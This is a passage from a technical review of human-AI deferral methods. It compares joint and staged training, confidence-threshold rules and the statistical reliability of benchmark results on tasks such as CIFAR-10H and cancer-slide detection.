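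The researchers first tried adding the two losses, with the human's weighted by q and the model's by 1 − q, but training was often unstable. Once trained, the system queries the human if q is greater than (1 − q) times the model's confidence. With q at 0.4, it queries the human when the model's confidence is 60% (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) and decides alone when the model's confidence is 90% (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54).

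The second system estimates the value of asking. It uses three networks, and an invented tissue slide shows how they work together:

1. The first network estimates the right answer from the slide alone. It gives cancer a 70% chance, so answering "cancer" without asking would be right 70% of the time.
2. The second predicts the pathologist's reply, with a 75% chance of "cancer" and 25% of "clear".
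3. The third estimates the right answer given both the slide and the reply. It gives cancer a 90% chance after "cancer" and a 10% chance after "clear", so the team would be right 90% of the time after either reply.
4. If asking costs as much as a tenth of a mistake, it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. That beats 0.7, so the system asks.

This system can overrule the human, because the third network treats the reply as evidence. It therefore merges answers as well as routing cases.

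In staged training, each network learns its own prediction task separately, and a final adjustment makes its probabilities more accurate. Joint training replaces the yes-or-no decision about whether to ask the human with a fraction, so that training can adjust all three networks to lower the team's blended loss. If the three networks' estimates were exactly right, staged training would already produce the best possible decisions. Joint training can help only because real networks make errors, which it can shift to cases where they do less harm.

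### Results on galaxies and tissue slides

For the Galaxy Zoo task, the networks sorted galaxies into five classes, with 10,000 images for training and 4,000 for testing.

The CAMELYON16 task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using the 127 slides that a panel of pathologists had read under time pressure. A pathologist with unlimited time supplied the correct answers. Another 270 slides had no panel answers, and the researchers used them to pretrain the models. A large image network first mapped the probability of cancer across each slide. The small networks being compared took features of that map as input, such as the size of the largest suspicious region.

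The researchers scored each team by total loss, which is its error rate plus a penalty for asking questions. They varied the penalty for one question from 0 to 0.2 of the penalty for a mistake. The table shows how much lower the value-of-asking system's loss was with joint training than with staged training. A negative number means joint training did worse.

| Task and network | Average cut in loss | Range across costs | Average cut when a missed cancer counts double |
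|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies, one layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% | |
| Galaxies, two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% | |
| Galaxies, two layers, 100 units | 8.9% | −1.1% to 13.5% | |
| Slides, one layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% | 5.1% |
| Slides, two layers, 20 units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Slides, two layers, 50 units | 0.03% | 0% to 2.3% | 1.7% |

Some of the differences on the slides were not statistically significant. The researchers' selection method may also have favored the joint models. For each penalty for asking, they trained joint models with several weightings of errors against questions, then reported the one with the lowest total loss. They don't describe a similar selection for the staged models.

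### What a percentage cut in loss means for accuracy

A 9% cut in loss may raise accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. Suppose a staged team is wrong on 10% of cases and consults the human on 30%, with a penalty of 0.1 per question. Its total loss is 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.13, so a 9% cut removes about 0.012. If all of that came from fewer mistakes, accuracy would rise from 90% to 91.2%.

| Cut in total loss | If the team only makes fewer mistakes | If the team only asks fewer questions |
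|---|---|---|
| 38.9% | Accuracy rises from 90% to 95.1% | Impossible, since asking nothing saves only 23% |
| 9% | Accuracy rises to 91.2% | It asks about 18% of cases instead of 30% |
| 4.5% | Accuracy rises to 90.6% | It asks about 24% |
| 2% | Accuracy rises to 90.3% | It asks about 27% |

The percentages look large because the loss they refer to is small. The loss can also fall while accuracy gets worse. If this team's error rate rose to 10.5% but it asked about only 10% of cases, its total loss would fall by 11.5%, to 0.115. That might be a good trade for a hospital short of pathologists.

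### How the model's errors moved

The errors on the tissue slides show most clearly how a model can adapt to its partner. The region mentioned earlier held 10% of the slides but over 68% of the pathologists' mistakes. There, the staged model had an error rate of 0.29, while the jointly trained model made no errors. The jointly trained model did worse in another region, where the pathologists were almost perfect.

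The model moved its errors to suit the human, as team training is supposed to make it do, but the team improved only slightly. A tenth of the 127 slides is about 13, so an error rate of 0.29 is only about four mistakes. Counting the extra errors elsewhere, total loss fell by 2%. The example comes from the largest network tested on the slides, for which the average reduction in loss across all costs was 0.03%.

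On the galaxy images, the jointly trained system queried the human less often about the most common class, which made up over 70% of the images and was easy for the machine, and more often about the difficult classes. On one difficult class, the jointly trained model made more errors than the staged model when each worked alone, but fewer when each had human help. Wilder and colleagues argue that the slight increase in queries for that class can't explain the improvement.

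### Capacity and unequal error costs

In the value-of-asking system, the gains shrank as the networks grew, which fits the theory about limited capacity. The system that treats the human's answer as final followed this pattern only on the slides, where joint training cut the loss by up to 20% with one layer and up to 15% with two layers of 20 units, but made no difference with 50 units. On the galaxies, joint training cut the loss more with two layers (29%) than with one (10–15%).

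Charusaie and colleagues tested the effect of classifier capacity more directly on CIFAR-10, with the simulated expert who knows five of the ten classes. The advantage of joint training shrank as they enlarged a small image classifier step by step while keeping the deferral rule's complexity fixed.

Wilder and colleagues argue for joint training on the grounds that simple models are still useful when there is too little data to train a larger one. But staged training can do better when the missing data are the human's answers, as the theory from Charusaie and colleagues suggested. In their test, it beat joint training when most of the training images lacked expert answers. Pretraining the joint model on those images narrowed the gap, but staged training remained ahead when expert answers were scarcest.

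The paper also proposes a method for choosing which cases to show the human. The method keeps a set of possible descriptions of where the human makes mistakes, and collects the human's answers on cases where those descriptions make different predictions. On synthetic data, it needed fewer human answers to reach a similar error rate. The theoretical guarantee assumes that one of the descriptions is exactly right, which is unlikely for a real radiologist.

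Joint training's gains on the slides also grew when errors were weighted unequally, though mostly by small amounts. When a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm, the average gain for the value-of-asking system with 50 units rose from 0.03% to 1.7%. For the system that treats the human's answer as final, joint and staged training had tied at 50 units under equal weights, but joint training led by up to 10% under unequal weights. Wilder and colleagues suggest that team training helps more when a model has to choose which errors to avoid.

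### Joint losses that damage the classifier

A jointly trained model may be inaccurate on the cases left to the human because training sacrifices accuracy on them to improve it on other cases. Mozannar and colleagues propose limiting this by adding an ordinary accuracy term to the joint loss. The classifier then still learns from deferred cases, which is useful when data are limited. Adding the term removes a theoretical guarantee, so they choose the deferral cutoff by testing the system on held-out data.

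A joint loss can also make the classifier worse without helping the team. Researchers call this underfitting, because the classifier does badly even on its training examples. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) traced one cause to the fixed penalty for asking the expert. When that penalty is above zero, the loss that Mozannar and Sontag introduced also rewards the network for giving some probability to every wrong class. For example, if a task has 100 classes, the penalty is 0.1 and the expert gets an image wrong, the loss is lowest when the network gives the right class a probability of only 10% and each other class 0.9%. This holds even if the right class is certain. The right class still ranks first, but by such a small margin that a network trained on limited data can easily confuse it with another.

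Narasimhan and colleagues avoided the problem by training with a cost of zero and adding the real cost only when they set the deferral rule. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with other neural networks as the experts, this beat the joint losses at most rates of deferral, especially low ones. When the cost of asking was high, the joint losses did clearly worse than an ordinary classifier that never deferred. These results are evidence against the joint losses when asking has a cost. They don't show that a classifier trained only for accuracy is best, because some of the classifiers had already been jointly trained at zero cost. The blended loss from Wilder and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because it puts the cost of asking in a separate term. *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* later fixed the problem in one-stage training as well.

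Having several experts creates a similar problem, even when there is no penalty for asking them. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that the usual joint losses make the network divide the same probability among the classes and the experts. Suppose the right class is certain and every expert is right 80% of the time. The network's ideal output for the right class then falls from 1/(1 + 0.8), or 56%, with one expert to 1/(1 + 16), or 6%, with 20.

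In their ImageNet test, each simulated expert was best at a different set of five dog breeds. The team's error rate rose from 42.7% with four experts to 48.0% with 20, even though adding experts should have helped. With another common loss function, it rose from 45.8% to 66.6%. On the mouse-bone images, which had labels from real people, the error rate rose from 15.2% with two annotators to 16.7% with eight, and the share of cases the system kept fell from 61% to 44%.

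Liu and colleagues address this by rewarding only one expert per training case, the one the network currently rates highest among those who answered correctly. This kept the error rate at 41–42% on ImageNet and lowered the error rate to 13.4% with eight mouse-bone annotators. They compared only joint methods, so their experiments show how to improve joint training but not whether it beats staged training.

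### Testing the schedule separately from the loss

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* compares joint training with training in stages on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each of eight simulated experts was right on 90% of images in two to four categories and on 10% of the others. The paper's new loss estimates the right class and each expert's chance of being right separately, so these estimates no longer have to share a fixed total probability.

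| Training | Loss | Networks | Team accuracy | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | New | Shared | 95.9% | 92.0% |
| Joint | New | Separate | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Staged | New | Separate | 95.5% | 91.3% |
| Joint | Older | Shared | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| Staged | Older | Separate | 90.4% | 91.3% |

With separate networks, training the two parts together or in stages worked almost equally well. This is expected mathematically because the new loss then splits into two independent problems. A shared network added about 0.4 points. Changing the loss added far more, about 2.6 points for joint training with a shared network and 5 points for staged training. The two older losses differ, and the researchers didn't tune the settings for each method, so the older staged method might do better than its 90.4%.

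The gain from sharing a network probably has a different cause from the gains Wilder and colleagues found. Their model gave up accuracy on some cases to help the team, while the classifier in the shared network became more accurate on its own. Learning to predict the experts' mistakes may have given it more useful features. It also had a wider network, because the researchers narrowed the separate networks to keep the total size equal.

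A more accurate classifier doesn't guarantee useful deferral. On Covertype, a forest-type classification task where the experts are five other models, a classifier trained alone scored 92.9%. Teams trained with the older joint losses scored 87.7% to 90.8%. The team trained with the new loss scored 93.4%, but its classifier scored 94.1% when it never deferred.

### Large pretrained models

The networks in the Fashion-MNIST comparison had only about 423,000 parameters, and those Wilder and colleagues compared had one or two layers. These results are weak evidence about large pretrained models, which have far more capacity and cost far more to retrain. The results on capacity suggest that joint training would improve large models less, though a large model adapted to a specialised task with few examples could still have room to improve.

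Joint training may be too expensive for a large model, even if it would be more accurate. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* notes that training such a model can take days or months. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) considers only deferral rules for a fixed classifier. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) also keeps a pretrained model fixed, but lets it hand over parts of an answer, such as a few words of a news summary, to an expert. The expert can use the finished parts as context, so dividing the work better may improve the result without retraining the model.

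## Do team-trained models beat a well-tuned confidence rule?

The simplest alternative to team training is to train a model for accuracy and add a confidence rule. In a broad 2023 benchmark, Mozannar and colleagues tested a new team-training loss against two such rules, the confidence threshold and the confidence comparison. The new loss beat the better of the two by about 5 points on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, but did no better on real human labels.

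### A loss that lets the model neglect deferred cases

The 2020 loss from Mozannar and Sontag normally pushes the network towards the right class even on cases that it is going to defer. The 2023 loss removes that pressure:

loss = −2 log[p(right class) + e · p(defer)]

As before, p is the probability the network gives to an output, and e is 1 if the human got the case right and 0 otherwise. When the human is wrong, only probability on the right class lowers the loss, so the network has to learn to classify the case. When the human is right, probability on "defer" counts as much as probability on the right class.

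If the human is right and the network gives 95% to "defer" and 1% to the right class, the new loss is 0.08, while the 2020 loss at full weight is 4.66. Nearly all of the 4.66 is a penalty for giving the right class a low probability, even though the human would have handled the case.

Mozannar and colleagues prove that if some available model and deferral rule make no errors together, minimising the new loss finds such a pair. This holds for linear models and many neural networks. The 2020 loss has no such guarantee. But minimising the new loss can be hard. They also prove, under a standard assumption about computation, that no efficient algorithm can always find a linear pair with an error rate much below 50%, even when a perfect pair exists.

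In practice, ordinary training came close to zero error on data with a perfect pair. It did less well on noisier synthetic data, where the best possible team had an error rate of 7.5%. With 1,000 training examples, the error rate was 17.8% with the new loss and 21.4% with the 2020 loss. An exact search over linear pairs reached 11.2%, but it is practical only for moderately sized problems.

### Seven methods on twelve tasks

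The benchmark includes five team-trained methods. Two are the new loss and the 2020 loss. A third, the "one-vs-all" loss from Verma and Nalisnick, treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question. The other two are the loss from Madras and colleagues and a method from Okati and colleagues that trains the classifier only on cases where it does better than the human. Okati's method was at a disadvantage because it normally uses probabilities for the human's answers, and here it had only the answers.

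Each method ran on five random splits of the data, with 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. The table shows the team's accuracy in percent. The last column is the team's accuracy with the new loss minus its accuracy with the better of the two confidence rules.

| Task | New loss | 2020 loss | One-vs-all | Madras | Okati | Threshold | Comparison | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
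| Synthetic, perfect pair exists | 97.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 99.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 91.8 | +6.1 |
| Synthetic, no perfect pair | 87.9 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 77.4 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 83.6 | +4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, simulated expert | 79.5 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 74.7 | 62.1 | +4.8 |
| COMPAS | 67.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 67.7 | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.9 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 95.3 | 94.9 | 96.6 | 96.8 | +0.1 |
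| Hate Speech | 92.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 92.1 | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 90.4 | 89.8 | 91.0 | 90.8 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 87.5 | 86.8 | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 80.2 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 80.9 | 79.2 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 75.5 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 60.4 | 65.5 | 75.6 | 74.3 | −0.1 |
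| X-rays, pneumothorax | 97.6 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 97.8 | −0.2 |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 89.9 | 90.5 | +0.8 |

The lead averages +5.1 points on the first three rows and −0.2 on the nine rows with real human labels, where it ranges from −1.0 to +0.8. Those nine rows come from five datasets, and the average is still −0.2 when each dataset is weighted equally. The table has no error bars, and some test sets contained only about 200 cases, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

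Picking the better confidence rule after seeing the results favors the baseline. On real labels, the new loss differs from the threshold rule by an average of about −0.1 points and from the comparison rule by +0.3. If we also pick the best of the five team-trained methods on each row, the average difference from the better confidence rule is 0.0.

The other team-trained methods did worse than the new loss on real labels. On average, they trailed the better confidence rule by 0.6 points (one-vs-all), 1.3 (the 2020 loss), 2.8 (Okati) and 3.1 (Madras). So a developer who picked a published team-training method before 2023 would probably have got lower accuracy on these datasets than with the confidence rule.

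### Why the synthetic leads didn't carry over

The synthetic data suit team training by design. Mozannar and colleagues split the data with a random boundary, so that a linear model can learn the right answers on one side but the answers on the other side are random. In the simplest version, the human knows all the random answers. Training a linear model for accuracy fits it to both sides, which makes it less accurate on the cases it should handle itself, whereas team training can ignore the random side.

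The CIFAR-10 row uses the usual expert, who knows five classes and guesses on the rest, and a small three-layer network as the classifier. The system trained with the Madras loss scored 55.0%, which is exactly this expert's own accuracy, so it probably deferred almost every image to the expert.

However, using a weak model isn't enough for team training to beat the threshold. The COMPAS model was linear, and the ImageNet-16H model was an existing network with only its last layer retrained, yet the threshold did better than the new loss on COMPAS and on three of the four ImageNet-16H rows. Team training also needs a human whose strengths the model can recognise from the case. The real labels in these datasets mix many people's answers, which may hide such strengths.

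A second possible explanation is that the new method ended up close to the baseline. Its loss combined a team term with the ordinary accuracy term described earlier, and the researchers used held-out data to choose the weight on each. With little weight on the team term, the system behaves like a confidence threshold, so a tie is to be expected when adapting to the human brings no benefit on the held-out data.

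The table omits two of the X-ray dataset's four tasks. On both, no method produced a team that beat the human, and the new method simply deferred to the human. Four methods tie at 97.8% on pneumothorax, perhaps because they all learned the same simple policy.

Mozannar and colleagues recommend the confidence comparison as "the first tool one applies to their setting". They recommend their own loss more broadly when accuracy is the goal, especially with limited models, and suggest the exact search for small datasets where linear models are suitable.

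They also write that the confidence comparison outperforms the threshold, but in their results on real labels the threshold did better on six of the nine rows, including all four from ImageNet-16H, and by 0.3 points on average. The comparison has to learn where people make mistakes, and ImageNet-16H has only 840 training images for that at each level of distortion. If the resulting estimate of human accuracy is poor, the comparison can do worse than the threshold, which doesn't use one.

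### How the CIFAR-10H result reversed

On CIFAR-10H, the 2020 loss beat the confidence comparison in one paper and lost to it in the next.

| | 2020 paper | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 loss | 96.29% | 96.0% |
| Confidence comparison | 95.09% | 96.8% |
| Lead of the 2020 loss | +1.2 points | −0.8 points |

The human alone scored 95.22% in the 2020 test, slightly more than the team using the baseline confidence comparison. Tuning the deferral cutoff on held-out images would probably have prevented this, since one possible cutoff sends every image to the human.

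The two tests differed in several ways:

- **Human labels.** In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag assumed that people had labelled only 5,000 images. They trained a model to predict where the human would be wrong, and used its guesses to fill in the missing human results for another 50,000 images. In 2023, every image had a human label, and 7,000 of them were available for training.
- **Classifier.** The 2023 systems started from a pretrained network. In 2020, the baseline's classifier learned only from the 50,000 images without human labels, while the team-trained network also learned from the other 5,000.
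- **Tuning.** In 2023, the researchers chose the weight α in the 2020 loss from four values. For every method, including the baselines, they kept the version from the training epoch with the best team accuracy on held-out data.
- **Testing.** The 2020 figures are averages over 10 random splits with 5,000 test images each. The 2023 figures come from five splits with 2,000 each.

Most of the reversal came from the baseline, which rose by 1.7 points between the papers while the team-trained score hardly changed. The baseline's improvement could be due to the pretrained network, the extra human labels or the choice of epoch, since neither paper varied these factors separately. The loss does not reliably produce the 1.2-point lead from 2020.

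The 2020 systems also used different amounts of human help. The team-trained system classified 52% of the images itself and was right on 99.2% of those, while the baseline classified 79% and was right on 96.1%. Mozannar and Sontag count this 3.1-point difference in the team-trained system's favor, but part of it may come from keeping fewer images, as in their CIFAR-10 tests.

### When is a confidence threshold enough?

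A confidence threshold uses no information about the human, so its strong performance is surprising. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) worked out when ignoring the expert does not hurt performance. They studied cascades, in which a small model passes some cases to a larger one, but the same mathematics applies when the expert is a human.

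The ideal rule ranks cases by the expert's advantage over the model, while a confidence threshold ranks them by the model's confidence alone. The two rules agree if they rank the cases in the same order, which is always true when the expert is equally reliable on every case.

A hypothetical example shows the difference. Three kinds of case occur equally often, and the human has time for a third of all cases.

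| Kind of case | Model right | Steady human right | Specialist human right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| C | 60% | 90% | 50% |

A confidence threshold sends kind C cases to the human, because the model is least confident on them. With the steady human, the team is then right on 88.3% of cases, and no other rule does better. With the specialist, the team is right on only 75.0%, which is worse than the model's 78.3% alone. Sending kind B instead would give 84.3%. If the specialist had unlimited time, the best threshold would send both B and C, and the team would be right on 81.0%. Tuning the cutoff helps, but it can't change the order in which the threshold ranks the cases.

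Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 experiments with simulated chest X-ray experts followed this pattern. The threshold and the confidence comparison performed equally well when the expert had a 70% chance of being right on every image. When the expert was more accurate on some images than others, the comparison did better than the threshold, and the team-trained system beat the threshold by roughly twice as much as it beat the comparison.

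Jitkrittum and colleagues tested deferral to a specialist using photographs from ImageNet. A small network trained on every category could defer to a larger network trained on all the dog photographs and a varying share of the rest. When the larger network was trained on all the photographs, a rule that took account of its confidence did little better than a threshold on the small network's confidence. When it was trained on only 2% or 4% of the non-dog photographs, the threshold wasted deferrals on cars and furniture that the larger network couldn't recognise. The rule that took account of the larger network's confidence deferred mainly on dogs and did much better.

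The threshold also fell behind when some training labels were random, because it deferred cases on which the larger network did no better. It also fell behind when categories that were rare in training were far more common in the test data.

That rule is impractical because it needs the expert's answer to determine whether to defer to the expert. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the expert's advantage from the first model's output alone. This helped in the same situations, especially at low rates of deferral, but it can overfit. When the dog specialist was also trained on 8% of the other photographs, its strengths were harder to predict, and one learned rule did well on its training data but failed to generalise, even though its network had only two small hidden layers. If the expert's mistakes are unpredictable, a learned rule can do no better than treat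 the expert as equally reliable everywhere, which is equivalent to using a confidence threshold.

All of these rules used fixed models, so the experiments show when a developer should model the expert but not whether retraining the classifier would help. They do suggest a simple check before team training. If a confidence comparison doesn't beat a threshold on held-out data, there may be no predictable human strengths for a team-trained model to adapt to.

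### Tests on noisy and blurred images

A deferral rule may also have to work on data that differ from its training set. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two methods that learn when to defer with five that apply a threshold to an estimate of the model's uncertainty. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in 101,442 photographs of the eye, about 3% of which showed the disease. All seven methods used the same type of network.

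The score was each system's balanced accuracy on the images it kept, meaning the average of its accuracy on diseased eyes and its accuracy on healthy eyes. Without deferral, the learned methods scored 71.1% and 74.6%, and the uncertainty methods scored from 67.4% to 76.6%. Good deferral should raise the score because it sends the hardest images to someone else.

Three of the uncertainty methods improved in this way, including a plain confidence threshold. The two learned methods improved at first, but one began to decline at about 15% deferral and the other at about 40%. One of them deferred mostly diseased eyes, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

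When the researchers added noise to the test images, only two uncertainty methods, a Bayesian network and SWAG, still worked as intended. SWAG measures how much the predictions vary between slightly different versions of the same network. One of the learned methods got worse at every rate of deferral, which means it was deferring images it would have classified correctly. Blurring did less damage. None of the models classified photographs from a different camera well enough for a comparison.

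This is useful evidence about robustness, but it doesn't test the main advantage of learned deferral. Neither learned method had human answers to train on. Their losses rewarded deferral equally on every image, as if the human were equally reliable on all of them, and in that case a threshold is already the best rule. Wundram and Baumgartner also scored only the images the systems kept, so the results don't show how accurate a team would have been. They acknowledge that they tested just two learned methods on one dataset.

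### Choosing the person without training

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) replaces the learned rule with conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's output into a set of plausible answers. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, then uses a sample of cases with known answers to work out how large the sets must be. If the set has one answer, the model decides. If it has more than one, such as "cat" and "dog", the case goes to the person who has been best at telling those answers apart.

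On CIFAR-10H, the best version was right on 99.57% of images. The model alone scored 92.39%, and choosing the most accurate available person for each image, with hindsight, scored 98.95%. The 99.57% isn't comparable to the 96.9% in the 2023 benchmark, because the human there was a random annotator, while here the system could choose among about 50 people for every image. When the same model's deferred images went to a random person, the team scored 96.9% at best, so nearly all the extra accuracy came from choosing the right person.

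The system also sent about 63% of the images to people, and it had each person's record on every image except the one being tested. With less information about each person, its accuracy fell below that of the best available person.

On ImageNet-16H, the best accuracy was 99.40%, compared with 99.14% for the model alone. The people had seen distorted images while the models saw clean ones, so people could add little, and the system consulted them on about 2% of images. For both datasets, the published figures use whichever setting gave the highest accuracy. The paper doesn't compare its method with any team-trained or learned-deferral system, so it shows that a simple method can work well but not that it beats learning to defer.

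### A learned rule for uneven experts

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* compares several deferral rules on the same fixed classifier. Its new rule uses two reweighted versions of the training data, one emphasising cases the model handles well and the other cases the expert handles well. A small network learns to tell the two versions apart, and the cases most typical of the expert's version go to the expert.

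The experiments used CIFAR-100 and two sets of medical images, with 11 runs per setting. The experts were other neural networks, usually larger than the classifier. On clean data, the new rule, the confidence threshold and the other learned rules performed about equally well.

The methods performed differently when the researchers degraded the data. In one test, 10 classes had random label errors. In another, 25 classes kept 500 training images each and the rest kept only 50 each. In a third, the expert saw only 20% of the images outside its specialty. The new rule came first or second in these settings and consistently beat the confidence threshold. On skin images with a specialist expert, the threshold did extremely badly, as expected from the theory.

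However, rules that learned about the expert did not always succeed. An established learned rule also did extremely badly on the skin images. Another rule, which predicts when the expert will be right and the model wrong, beat the new rule in two settings but failed with a specialist on tissue images, possibly because it overfitted. A developer who expects to work with an expert with uneven skill would have to test several rules on data from that expert.

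### What a fair baseline needs

A comparison isolates the effect of team training only if the team-trained model and the baseline start from the same network and training data. If only one system has a pretrained network or 5,000 extra images, the measured gain also includes the effect of that difference. Ideally, both models would also use the same kind of deferral rule, so that only the classifier's training differs.

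A fair comparison also requires tuning both systems equally. In the 2023 benchmark, Mozannar and colleagues tuned the new method's loss and its deferral cutoff on held-out data. They also tuned a cutoff for the threshold rule, but not for the confidence comparison, which deferred whenever its estimate of the human's chance of being right was higher than the model's confidence. A fairer version would defer when that estimate exceeds the model's confidence by a margin tuned on the same held-out data. All the methods also shared one learning rate on each dataset, which may suit some losses better than others.

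Calibration matters most for the confidence comparison. Suppose a model's confidence is 99% on cases where it is right 90% of the time, and the human is right on 95% of them. The comparison assigns these cases to the model and loses 5 points of accuracy on them. A threshold is less sensitive to calibration. If the model overstates its confidence in the same way everywhere, the cases stay in the same order and a tuned cutoff corrects for the error. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out cases. Mozannar and Sontag used it for both confidence rules in their chest X-ray test but don't mention doing so for CIFAR-10H.

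Finally, the systems should defer the same share of cases, preferably at rates chosen in advance. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) does this in an analysis of a small language model's answers. The model never defers, but the researchers calculated how accurate the results would be if another AI model took over some of the cases. They registered four deferral rates in advance, then compared the model's own confidence, a learned rule, random choice and perfect choice at each rate. Random choice is a useful baseline because a rule that can't beat it doesn't help identify which cases to defer. Setting aside the least confident 20% of the 1,218 answers left 975, of which 25 (2.6%) were wrong, compared with 7.3% of all answers. The answers set aside therefore included about 64 of the 89 errors, while a random fifth would have included about 18.

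The 2020 chest X-ray test comes closest to meeting these requirements. Mozannar and Sontag used the same network for every system, calibrated the baselines and compared the systems at every level of coverage. But they tuned the team-trained system separately for each of the five medical conditions, while the baselines used one model trained on all five together. They also used a simulated expert.

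## How statistically reliable are the reported gains?

On benchmarks with real human labels, team-trained models and confidence rules usually score within one percentage point of each other. Most of the test sets are too small to measure such differences reliably, and researchers' tuning and reporting choices can produce differences just as large.

### The precision of a single score

Mozannar and colleagues tested each system on a random 20% of each dataset. A different 20% would have given a slightly different score, even for the same system. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation:

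standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a system has accuracy p on n test cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). On COMPAS, the systems were right on about 67% of 200 defendants, so the standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33/200), or 3.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between 60% and 74%.

The last column shows the largest gap, in either direction, between the new loss and the better confidence rule.

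| Dataset | Test cases | Standard error of one score | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 200 | 3.3 points | 0.8 points |
| ImageNet-16H | 240 | 1.8–2.8 | 1.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 800 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10H | 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Hate Speech | 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The gap on COMPAS amounts to fewer than two defendants, and the gap on CIFAR-10H to two images.

### Comparing two systems on the same cases

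These standard errors overstate the uncertainty about one system's lead over another, because both systems are tested on the same cases. If a test set contains many hard images, both scores fall and the gap between them changes little. Only cases where exactly one system is right affect the lead, and McNemar's test uses only those cases.

Suppose system A gets 1,938 of 2,000 images right and system B gets 1,920, a lead of 18 images or 0.9 points. If each system had its own separate set of 2,000 images, equally good systems would differ by at least this much about 12% of the time. But both saw the same images, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often they disagreed:

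- If exactly one system was right on 40 images, A won 29 of them and B won 11. With equally good systems, each of these images is like a coin toss, and 40 tosses come out at least this uneven only 0.6% of the time.
- If exactly one system was right on 120 images, A won 69 and B won 51. The lead is still 18 images, but a split this uneven happens by chance about 12% of the time.

Pairing helps most when two systems make mostly the same mistakes, so it may help less with team training, which deliberately moves a model's mistakes to different cases.

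The published accuracies don't show how often the systems disagreed. If exactly one system was right on 5% of cases, a lead on a single split would need to be about 3.1 points on COMPAS, 2.8 on ImageNet-16H, 1.5 on the X-rays, 1.0 on CIFAR-10H and 0.6 on Hate Speech to be significant at the usual 5% level. None of the gaps in the table is that large. The two-image gap on CIFAR-10H would not be significant under any pattern of disagreement. Even if the systems disagreed on only two images and the same system was right on both, that would happen by chance half the time.

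Another method is the paired bootstrap. To compare language models, *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) resamples the test cases 1,000 times, scores every method on the same resamples and records how much the differences in score vary. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025), which studies deferral from one language model to another, also resampled its test sets 1,000 times. The 95% interval for its method's lead over a confidence threshold excluded zero on every dataset and at every deferral rate tested. Researchers could do the same with human experts if they saved each system's answer to every case.

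### Why five splits are not five experiments

Mozannar and colleagues averaged their scores over five random splits. This reduces chance variation, but by less than five new datasets would, because the splits overlap. Any two training sets share about 70% of their cases. The five test sets together cover only about 67% of the dataset, and some cases appear in several.

Even if the researchers had tested every case in each dataset exactly once, a lead would have to reach about 1.4 points on COMPAS, 1.3 on ImageNet-16H, 0.7 on the X-rays, 0.4 on CIFAR-10H and 0.3 on Hate Speech to be statistically significant, assuming 5% disagreement. Only the new loss's 0.8-point lead on one X-ray task, airspace opacity, would be significant, and only narrowly. With nine independent comparisons and no real differences, at least one would appear significant by chance about 37% of the time.

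A robotics paper, *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), had a similar problem because it used each test scene three times. Treating the repeats as independent can make p-values too small, so the paper relied on intervals from resampling whole scenes, each with all three repeats. A deferral study could likewise resample whole cases, each with all its results.

Repeated runs also measure only the effects of what researchers change between runs. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) used four training seeds, the random numbers that set a network's starting point, but kept the data splits and expert answers fixed. The spread between its runs shows how stable the training is, but not how the results would change with new cases or other experts.

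People's answers vary too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* tracked the CIFAR-10H workers' accuracy across their 200 images. The workers were right 94.9% of the time on average, but 18 workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of the session. Chance may explain some of these drops, since a worker with a steady accuracy of 85% would have a drop that large about 2% of the time. Retraining a model on the same recorded answers can't reveal this variation.

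### How papers report uncertainty

Papers on learning to defer differ in how many runs they use and in what their error bars mean.

| Paper and test | Repeats | What it reports | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
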